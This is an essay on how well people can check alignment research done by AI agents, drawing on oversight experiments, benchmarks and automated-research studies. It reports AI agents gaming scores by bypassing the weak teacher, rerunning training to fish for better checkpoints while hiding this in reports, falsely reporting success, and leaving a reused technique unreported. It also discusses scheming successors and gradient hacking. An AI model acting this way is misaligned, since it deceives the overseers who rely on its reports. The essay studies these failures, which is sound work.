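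People given the three paragraphs worked faster than those given the full article and judged about as accurately. People given the AI's explanations were also fast, but they accepted more of the wrong answers. Some evidence suggested that the explanations did more harm when the answer was complicated. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may judge complicated answers more accurately by going back to the full article.

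People can check some unfamiliar work quite well if they have the original to compare it with, and an explanation can help them less than a few relevant paragraphs. These explanations were unusually bad because the AI had instructions to justify each answer, true or not. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead, and Irons and colleagues kept those explanations in the study. An AI asked to look for errors could do better, and researchers have tested such assistants in oversight experiments.

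A source helps people catch only the errors that contradict it. Someone can see that "Alberta, Canada" conflicts with an article about Scotland without knowing anything about the bird or the method. The researcher could confirm that the agent had used all 2,000 records and copied the 30% correctly from the program's output, but she couldn't tell from her records whether Cox regression was the right method for them.

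### From medicine and code to research

Programmers' work faces a stricter check than most researchers' work, because code has to run. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers whose output doubled with AI and found no rise in the share of changes that were later reverted, or undone. That share should have risen if reviewers had been letting through many more errors that broke things. This is a good sign, and it comes from ordinary work without planted errors.

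But a revert happens only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. Developers often repair a mistake by adding more code instead. If a program runs smoothly but reports a slightly wrong number, nobody may ever notice. Reverts therefore capture only some of the errors that reviewers missed and others later caught, and none that nobody caught. And even if the share of changes reverted stays the same, twice as much output means about twice as many reverted changes.

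Silent errors are more common in research than in programming. If the employee study were software, it would have passed every test the researcher knew how to write, and no one would have reverted it. So the steady revert rate is good evidence about the parts of research that resemble programming, such as building a tool or processing a dataset, but much weaker evidence about whether an analysis supports its conclusion.

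The medical experiments are closer to that second kind of work, because participants had to judge a conclusion they couldn't test on the spot. The experiments probably make such work look harder than it is in one respect, since participants had to decide within minutes. A researcher who doubts an analysis can rerun it, try it on invented data or put it aside for a week. She might catch errors that a radiologist with one image and one suggestion would miss, but only if she doubts the analysis in the first place.

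In other respects, the experiments may overstate how well people would catch AI errors in research. The AI in them was wrong on between a sixth and a half of the cases, which gave participants many reasons to be suspicious, whereas a good AI research assistant might be wrong so rarely that people stop watching for errors. Doctors can also learn from what happens to their patients. For example, a biopsy will often show whether a radiologist read a mammogram correctly. It can take years to discover that a research result is wrong, and some results are never clearly tested, so an experienced researcher may have had less practice than an experienced radiologist at finding out when her own judgement is wrong.

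These experiments also don't show how one person's catch rate changes between familiar and unfamiliar work. An experienced alignment researcher reviewing an analysis from a neighbouring field is in a similar position to the senior engineer who is new to Rust, and would presumably catch more of the AI's errors than a beginner but fewer than a specialist in that field. The radiologist results make the direction of that difference fairly believable, but we can't use them to estimate its size in research.

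## Why is alignment research hard to check even for specialists?

A statistician could have told the researcher with the employee records what was wrong with her 30% figure. In the medical experiments, somebody knew the right diagnosis even when the person looking at the photograph or mammogram didn't. On some questions in alignment research, even the specialists are unreliable judges, and they may never learn that they were wrong.

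### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, which Leike described in 2024. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Writing a program that sends 1,000 questions to a model and records its replies is a crisp task, because the program either does this or doesn't.

A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People can still supervise many fuzzy tasks easily. For example, they can recognise an image of a bus even though they can't say exactly what makes it one. An example from alignment research is reading transcripts to see whether a model refused to help build a weapon. A few transcripts will be borderline, but most readers will judge most of them correctly.

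Human judgement is systematically flawed on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Suppose a model answers 98% of the questions in an honesty evaluation truthfully. Someone has to decide whether it would also tell the truth when a lie would serve it better and it had no reason to suspect a test. Two experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same result, and neither can prove the other wrong before people are using the model.

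Asking twenty specialists such a question and going with the majority helps if their mistakes are random, but not if they all share the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Most of them believed in it without good evidence, so a vote would have confirmed the error. It took an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 to change their minds.

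### How honest research could reach a false conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues ask what could go wrong when AI agents help to assess whether their own successor is safe. By "safe" they mean that the successor isn't scheming, which they define as strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either, so nobody sabotages the work. They also leave aside cases where researchers know they have failed to align the successor, since the laboratory could then hold it back. They worry that the research could look convincing and the assessment could be favourable even though the successor is unsafe.

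Alignment is harder to measure than capability. To make a model more capable, a laboratory can train it, test it on a benchmark that measures something close to what the laboratory wants, adjust the training and try again. It can't test alignment by putting a model in a position to do serious harm and watching what happens. It has to rely on proxies, such as honesty evaluations, experiments on weaker models, and probes for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the model's behaviour in real use, a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

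The evidence that people judge such things badly is mostly historical. Besides the aether, Bowkis and colleagues point to whole fields that rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on unproductive ones. These cases show that specialists can be wrong together for a long time, but not how often this happens. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that science has generally progressed, because researchers kept testing their ideas and dropped the ones that failed.

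Training can then make the remaining errors harder to find. If people reward an agent for work that looks right to them, it learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, but the reward doesn't discourage the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80 of them. If training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, the agent still makes 28 errors, and reviewers catch 8. Their catch rate has dropped from 80% to 29%, even though they are just as good at reviewing.

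The reviewers miss the same 20 errors before and after training, so the training does no direct harm in this example. But they now find a tenth as many errors and may conclude that the agent is ten times as reliable, when it is less than four times as reliable. If they then check less or give the agent more important work, the 20 errors become more dangerous. Training could also increase the number of missed errors if the agent learns to make its mistakes less visible instead of making fewer.

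AI errors may also be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Anyone who opened the folder might still notice such an odd mistake, so subtler clues are more worrying. Models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from slight clues, so they might recognize a test written by an AI from wording that looks ordinary to a person.

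Agents can also produce research much faster than people. Even if they make mistakes no more often, there will be more errors in total, and hurried reviewers will catch a smaller share of them. Once agents design the measures of alignment as well as optimise for them, a flaw in one measure will carry over into every later study that uses it. Much more capable agents might defend a safety claim with concepts that people don't have, and then reviewers couldn't find an error however long they looked.

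Today's errors are mostly cruder. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, while GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. Both are older models, and people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The argument that errors will become harder to catch is therefore mainly a prediction, based more on how training works than on measurements of what reviewers miss.

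### Learning without safe feedback

Alignment researchers can't count on another experiment to reveal a mistake in time, because a wrong safety assessment may do harm before anyone corrects it. Physicists were wrong about the aether, but they could run more experiments and give it up, and their mistake did no serious harm in the meantime.

The lack of feedback also affects how far we can trust specialists' intuition. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied the skilled intuition of people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the situation offers regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide. They add that professionals often have real intuition for some parts of their job and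 not for others.

Alignment researchers seem to be in this position. A researcher who has trained hundreds of models quickly found out each time whether the training had worked, so her hunch that the next run will fail is worth taking seriously. She has had no such practice at predicting whether a model with good honesty scores will scheme after deployment. Her experience may make the question feel familiar, but she hasn't learned how often her answers to it are right.

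Alignment researchers do get some feedback. Developers find out when current models deceive users or ignore instructions, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can judge how well their techniques work on models less capable than people. Those models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. But researchers still have to judge whether a technique that works on a weak model will also work on one more capable than they are, and they can't safely find out by trying it.

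### When studies share an assumption

An overall safety assessment combines many studies. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it can be badly wrong even if none of the individual studies is, because the studies may all be uncertain about the same thing.

Suppose a laboratory thinks a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and runs ten studies on it. If the model is safe, each study is certain to give a reassuring result. If it is unsafe, each study has a 50% chance of giving one. All ten results are reassuring.

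If the studies are independent, an unsafe model has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of passing them all. Out of 1,024 safe models and 1,024 unsafe ones, all the safe models and, on average, one unsafe model would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 1 in 1,025 chance of being unsafe, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, every study will be reassuring even when the model is unsafe. About 102 of the 1,024 unsafe models pass because the assumption fails, and about one more passes by luck. That makes 103 unsafe models among the 1,127 that pass, or about 9%. A laboratory that treated the studies as independent would report a risk more than 90 times too low.

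The table shows how the risk changes with the number of studies and what they share:

| Evidence, all of it reassuring | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 0.1% |
| Ten studies, with a 1% chance that their shared assumption is false | 1.1% |
| Ten studies, with a 10% chance that their shared assumption is false | 9.2% |
| A hundred studies, with a 10% chance that their shared assumption is false | 9.1% |
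| Two sets of five, each with its own separate assumption that has a 10% chance of being false | 1.6% |

Adding ninety studies of the same kind barely changes the risk, but basing half of the original ten on a different assumption cuts it to less than a fifth. AI agents can easily run ninety more studies, so a laboratory could collect a great deal of evidence that adds very little.

The example supposes that a false assumption would make unsafe models look safe. If it made the results random instead, ten reassuring results in a row would be very unlikely, and the risk would stay near 0.1%. But failures that hide danger are realistic. For example, if a model can recognise when people are testing it, every study that assumes it can't may give reassuring results for the same reason.

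Studies can share assumptions for several reasons. Copies of one AI model have the same training and may make the same mistakes. Human reviewers share biases, and whole groups of papers may depend on one theory of how models work. Some of these links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique to examine a model's internals. When the links are unknown, nobody can say whether the chance of a shared failure is 1% or 10%. Choosing between those figures changes the answer in the table from about 1% to about 9%, and the choice is itself a fuzzy judgement that is hard to supervise.

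The links between studies can also change. Bowkis and colleagues mention gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If a new model learned to do this, every study that had ruled it out could become invalid at once, including studies that had seemed unrelated.

A laboratory could try to simplify the problem by basing its assessment on a few key studies. But if an AI agent chose them, people would have to trust its judgement about which studies matter most. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These could help with the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

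### How often do alignment researchers agree?

The argument so far is that specialists judge fuzzy questions badly, but it doesn't measure how badly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested specialists on one such task, choosing between research proposals. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5.

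The four researchers then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

Researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after it, when chance would give 50%. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, where it reached 68%. These made up 65 of the 353 comparisons at that stage. Strongly confident researchers had agreed with others 59% of the time before discussion, and with so few comparisons the rise to 68% could be luck. So the study doesn't clearly show that discussion helped.

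For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The study uses this figure as its estimate of human performance, but it applies to pairs that at least one specialist found clear, and specialists hardly agreed on ordinary pairs.

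Specialists can judge better than chance even when they often disagree. If two people are each right with probability a and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% would then mean each is right about 62% of the time, and 77% would mean about 87%. But if they share blind spots, they could agree often and be wrong together. The benchmark can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it records what the researchers preferred and not how the proposed research turned out.

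Some of the disagreement would be easy to fix. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort the disagreements by cause. It attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal and 6% to both finding it confusing. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals individually and another 60 to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal. With more time, they would presumably have misread fewer.

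In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed because they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. More reading time wouldn't settle whether a technique will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently.

The task may also have been harder than judging research usually is. One model wrote all three proposals for each question, so some may have been about equally good, in which case disagreeing about them would not be a mistake. The researchers also sometimes judged proposals outside their own area of AI safety, so the results partly reflect unfamiliarity. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies match people to narrower areas of expertise, which would help show how much disagreement remains among people who know the subject best.

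### Can AI models judge the proposals instead?

AI models did worse than the researchers on the 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the rest ranged from about 41% to a little above 50%. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so only Fable 5 scored above chance, and only narrowly. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

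The models did poorly partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered the research question, which the instructions had told both people and models not to do. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%, not far below the researchers.

The comparison with people is also a little unfair to the models. Researchers chose the preferred proposals after discussing them with a colleague, whereas each model judged alone and reasoned for an average of a few thousand tokens at most. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, so it might do better still with more time and a chance to look up earlier work. Neither the researchers nor the models gave the considered opinion a laboratory would want before committing months of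 work.

A model that judged research better than the ten researchers would lose marks on TASTE whenever it correctly disagreed with them. TASTE is therefore better evidence that specialists disagree than that models have poor judgement.

Models perform very differently when a task has a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested them on eight open-ended problems typical of AI development. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human expert on these problems. It was as effective as an expert with 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

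The two benchmarks test different skills, so they don't show that the lack of a score is what holds models back on safety proposals. In TasteVal a model could try an idea and see whether it worked, while in TASTE it had to predict how good an idea was from a description. But alignment researchers face both kinds of task, because they can test ways to raise a score but have to predict whether a higher score will mean a safer model.

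### Human research has the same faults

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that these problems aren't new, because human alignment researchers also rely on proxies, share assumptions and want their colleagues to approve of their work. Leike's case for optimism rests partly on the same point.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains such errors, but argue that AI research will contain more that reviewers miss. Their best reason is probably that AI errors will be correlated, since a thousand copies of one model have far more in common than a thousand people do. Another of their reasons, that AI will make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, could count for or against their conclusion. If agents and people have different blind spots, each may catch errors that the other would miss, and a laboratory that used both could produce better research than either would alone. Nobody in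 this debate has yet measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI-written alignment research than in similar work by people.

Even if AI research turns out to be no worse than human research, that doesn't make it safe to rely on. In the numerical model, a person who couldn't recognise her own errors did better with AI than alone on unfamiliar, high-stakes work, but she did better still by dropping the question. For a laboratory, the equivalent is not deploying the model. The comparison with human research therefore helps a laboratory decide who should do the research, but the decision to deploy depends on how good the resulting assessment is.

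### Much alignment work is empirical

Another reply is that much of alignment research isn't fuzzy. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists safety problems with numerical results that anyone can check. Carlsmith calls such problems "number-go-up" tasks. They include making models harder to jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules) and auditing games, in which researchers try to find a flaw that others have planted in a model. AI agents have already done well on some alignment tasks with a clear score. If they took over this work, people would have more time for the parts that need judgement.

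This is a good reason to hand over some of the work, and the time saved could matter a lot because so few people work in the field. But frmsaul also points out that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. It is harder to measure whether a safety technique will keep working as models get smarter, and the overall assessment depends on that.

Tasks that look well defined can also involve judgment calls. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret what the model does. Each choice may seem minor, and the agent may report a single number. A reviewer can confirm that number by running the code again, but still has to judge whether the agent tested for the right behaviours in the right situations.

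Research that makes AI more capable has fewer of these problems, because its results are generally easier to measure. Sherburn estimates that leading models' skill at choosing experiments, measured by how much computing power it is worth compared with an expert's, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If AI keeps improving fastest at research whose results can be scored, it will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, and within alignment it will produce experimental results faster than people can interpret them.

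## How has alignment research done by AI been checked so far?

AI agents have beaten human researchers on some alignment problems. In two demonstrations from Anthropic in 2026, the agents tried to raise a score that software calculated, so nobody had to judge each idea. People at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, have judged AI research by reading it closely, and the AI did much worse by that standard.

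### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026 Anthropic had AI agents research weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from answers that a weaker model rates as good. Some of those answers are wrong, and the aim is for the strong model to outperform the weak one despite them. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves.

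The agents tried to raise a score called performance gap recovered. It compares the strong model's results after training with two others, the weak teacher's own results and the results the strong model would get if it trained on correct answers:

Performance gap recovered = (result with weak teacher − teacher's own result) / (result with correct answers − teacher's own result)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% right after training on correct answers. If it gets 75% right after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a score of 0.75. A strong model that only matches its teacher scores 0.

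Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days and reached 0.97. In the example, the researchers' method would have brought the strong model to about 65% and the agents' method to about 79%.

The agents worked 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they worked 112 hours combined. The result therefore shows how much research a laboratory can buy this way, but not that an agent achieves more per hour than a person.

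People gave each agent a different vague suggestion to start from, such as changing how much weight training gives to different examples. The agents then designed their own experiments, shared their findings on a forum and sent their ideas to a server that returned the score.

The server could measure how well the strong model did, but not whether it had learned from the weak teacher. On maths tasks, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task, where the strong model had to predict whether a program was right, an agent ran the program against some tests and used the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified both entries. A high score earned this way is not evidence that a weak teacher can train a stronger model, because the teacher wasn't used.

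Anthropic could calculate the score only because it had the correct answers. People supervising a system that knows more than they do may not have those answers, and would have to trust a method because it had worked on other problems. So how well the methods worked in new settings matters more than the score of 0.97.

The agents' methods had mixed results on tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse at coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea in that trial and scored it in a simple way, so the method may have had benefits that weren't detected. But Anthropic also found that agents tend to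 exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

### Ten failures with public benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on a wider range of problems in the second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), and checked more thoroughly whether the methods carried over. The agents tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading). They worked on each failure in a small open model with two to seven billion parameters.

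Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure at the same time, after other agents had surveyed earlier research. Each agent went through the same loop:

1. It read the survey and the other agents' results, then chose a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper, before it had any results to explain.
3. AI monitors read the code. They rejected any method that used test data, copied answers from a stronger model or differed from its description.
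4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others and began again.

This went on for up to 48 hours. The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much training had closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. It then combined these figures with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score about 25%, compared with an ordinary average of 30%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

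Chen and colleagues give three reasons for choosing these problems. Public benchmarks already measure them, at least approximately. Progress on them depends on a slow cycle of proposing a method, training a model and checking the result, which takes up researchers' time. They are also comparatively safe to automate, because methods are judged on benchmarks chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, where flawed human judgement could let errors through.

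People still had to judge the benchmarks. Before accepting one, Chen and colleagues looked through roughly 25 of its questions and 25 responses from models, according to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the study on Anthropic's alignment blog. Human judgement therefore went mainly into choosing the tests, which was far less work than assessing all 1,601 methods the agents proposed across the runs. Spending an hour on each method would have taken one person about 40 working weeks.

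### Did the methods work outside the tests?

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. In all ten cases, the method that scored highest on the known benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Some of the hidden benchmarks closely resembled the known ones. For power seeking, the agents worked with one set of text-adventure games, and the hidden test used other games from the same collection. For prompt injection, the change was larger, from short text tasks to tasks where the model acts as an agent and uses tools.

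A third check used Petri, an auditing tool, instead of fixed questions. In Petri, one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour, and a model then grades the worst behaviour in the conversation. The new methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison. This is better evidence than a rise in the agents' own score, because the agents hadn't been working towards the Petri results in these runs.

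However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and graded the conversations. Claude models had also devised the methods and approved the code. If these models make the same mistakes about what counts as deception, the audit could miss the behaviour that the training missed. The benchmarks with fixed scoring rules offer some protection, but others also relied on an AI judge.

The checks were also weak at detecting side effects. A method was supposed to leave the model's general ability intact, which the scoring program measured with tests of maths, general knowledge and following instructions. But the program rejected a method only if the trained model's margin of error lay entirely below the untrained model's. According to the blog version, this usually required a score to fall by 11 to 13 points.

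Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. The training probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, and the automatic check did not catch this for any of the ten methods.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On each of the seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

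The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could test a method, see its score and try again. The agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison between the two groups. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability. The researchers might have fixed some of these three if they could have run even one experiment.

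Picking the best of 150 scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the highest score would still be about eight points too high. The hidden benchmark and the audits show that the methods help, but they don't correct the measured size of the agents' lead over people.

Another experiment tested whether the agents needed human direction. Thirty runs began with one of the researchers' ideas, and in 30 others the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that on problems like these, a researcher adds little by telling the agents where to begin. It doesn't show that the agents could manage without human ideas, because they could draw on the same survey of earlier research in all 60 runs.

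In the study's closest approach to real use, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early Opus to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version, which had the full training, scored 72%.

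The result is striking for so little data, though the 65% may overstate how well the method works, because this time the agent was working towards the Petri score itself. The audit also covered only the ten failures, but the full training has to deal with others too. Chen and colleagues say they didn't test whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks, which a model usually gets before release.

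### When people read the research

A score can also fail to show how a result came about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how people at Epoch AI reviewed machine learning research by two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The reviewers compared the results with those in a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

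Neither model came close to matching the human paper's improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, and 15% when Owen and Bye counted only the legitimate part of the method and compared results after similar training times. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its report claimed one.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating almost the same training run. Results vary by chance from run to run, so with enough repeats even a useless method will produce a good result. Fable 5's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its report mentioned the repeats only briefly, and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also described the new techniques in detail, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

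The agent in the invented employee study could have done something similar, analysing slightly different versions of the records until mentoring looked helpful and then reporting only the last analysis. The researcher would have seen the same readable script and tidy chart.

Sol's report left out the runs that contained the problem, so a careful reader would have found almost nothing to object to. Owen and Bye found the problem because they could also read the record of the model's actions and reasoning. Reviewers who see only the finished paper, as conference reviewers of human work usually do, would probably miss errors of this kind in AI research.

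The same trick appeared in the August study. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39, only one of which had reached the top three for its failure, but nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed.

Owen and Bye's review can't show what share of errors reviewers catch either, because it examined only a few projects and the reviewers had no list of known errors to compare with the ones they found. They also knew which technique the models were supposed to match, so when a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score, they recognised that it had rebuilt part of that technique without reporting it. Someone reviewing original alignment research wouldn't have an existing solution to compare it with.

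### Graders who do the same work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own everyday work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Every piece of work would still have been rejected or sent back for changes if a person had submitted it. The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, since they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

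Such graders can notice mistakes that a test of whether the code worked would miss. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment had run and the numbers were real, but someone who has run many such experiments knows that missing answers often come from a bad setting and would check that first.

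Graders like these also know what the work is for, so a colleague who needs to use a report can see when it leaves out the most important result. A benchmark would miss that omission if its makers hadn't thought to test for it. In the medical experiments, people often missed problems that an AI hadn't pointed out. A grader who already knows what a good answer contains is better able to notice such problems.

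A second round in November tested six models, including newer ones from both companies. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Two of the six were at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so high benchmark scores didn't guarantee work that Epoch's staff would accept from a colleague.

The result is slightly narrower than it sounds. Before the October report, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes tasks once AI is good enough at them, models can keep failing all the remaining tasks while doing more and more of the actual work.

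This kind of grading is also slow, and it depends on people who know the task well. Epoch's staff were judging familiar work by agreed standards. Alignment researchers lack such standards for many of their own questions, and in TASTE they barely agreed on ordinary pairs of research proposals. Careful grading by specialists would probably catch a bad experimental setting in an alignment study, but would be less reliable for judging whether the study shows that a model is safe.

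### Why the successes are where checking is cheap

The agents' clearest successes came on problems where software could score each attempt within minutes or hours. This is partly because researchers chose such problems, since they can't demonstrate a success without some way to recognise it. Anthropic picked weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single, objective measure, and describes it as unusually well suited to automation. If AI were already good at the parts of alignment research that are harder to score, studies like these wouldn't show it.

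But quick checking also helped the agents do the work. They could try about 150 methods on one failure and keep only those that worked. If a specialist had needed a day to judge each method, judging them all would have taken 30 working weeks. The agents would then have had to choose most of their methods without feedback, and in TASTE most models were close to chance at choosing between safety proposals. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

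The results from April and August are therefore good evidence that AI can improve a model's score on a known failure, and often its behaviour in related situations. We can't learn from them how well AI would decide which failures to look for, because people had already decided that.

Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, so agents would have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, which would make every test slow. In the August study, five agents had 48 hours to work on each failure. If each test had taken 48 hours, they could have tried five methods instead of about 150.

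## Can AI help people check work they do not understand?

In the August study, software scored every method the agents tried, but a person has to judge the researcher's 30% figure or a claim that a model is safe to deploy, because no software exists to score them. That person might judge them better with help from another AI. This is an example of scalable oversight, the term researchers use for any method that lets people judge AI work they could not judge reliably on their own.

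### Critique, debate and decomposition

In critique, one AI does the work and another points out flaws in it. A critic might tell the researcher that the 30% makes sense only if mentoring has the same effect throughout, and suggest comparing leaving rates before and after six months. She would never have thought of this comparison, but she can make it once somebody suggests it. Critique assumes that the judge can recognise a real flaw and dismiss a false one.

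In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Each side attacks the weakest step in the other's argument, so a dispute about the whole employee study might narrow to whether mentored people still leave less often after their first six months. The judge then has to decide only that point. The method assumes that she can, and that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If she tends to favour longer or more confident speeches, the debaters have a reason to give those instead of sound arguments.

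Decomposition splits a question into parts that a person can answer. It depends on that person being able to judge each part, and on the right answers to the parts adding up to the right answer overall. For the employee study, the parts might be whether the script loaded the right file, whether it kept all 2,000 records and whether the effect of mentoring fades. If the AI that splits the question leaves out the last part, the researcher can answer the others correctly and still accept the 30% figure.

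### What a method has to beat

If an AI is right 75% of the time, a person who accepts all its answers is also right 75% of the time, without any effort or understanding. If people using an oversight method are right 73% of the time, they do worse than if they had accepted every answer, even if they would have been right only 55% of the time alone.

Many debate experiments compare debate with a single AI adviser that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so people who trust the adviser are right only 50% of the time. A real assistant usually gives the answer it rates most likely, so deferring to it is a much harder baseline for debate to beat.

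Even a method that beats deference may not help people find errors. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and accepts the AI's answers to the rest. If the AI is right 75% of the time on both the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't, she scores 85%, which is better than either could do alone. But she has caught no errors on questions she couldn't already answer, and her advantage will disappear as the AI learns what she knows. A useful method therefore also has to help on questions where the AI is wrong and the person doesn't know the answer.

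In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspect that people used this strategy in an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where people who chatted with a model did better than both the model and people working alone. But on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6), and those who sent none did best. This suggests that questioning the model wasn't what helped them, although harder questions may have led to longer chats.

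### Twenty minutes of research

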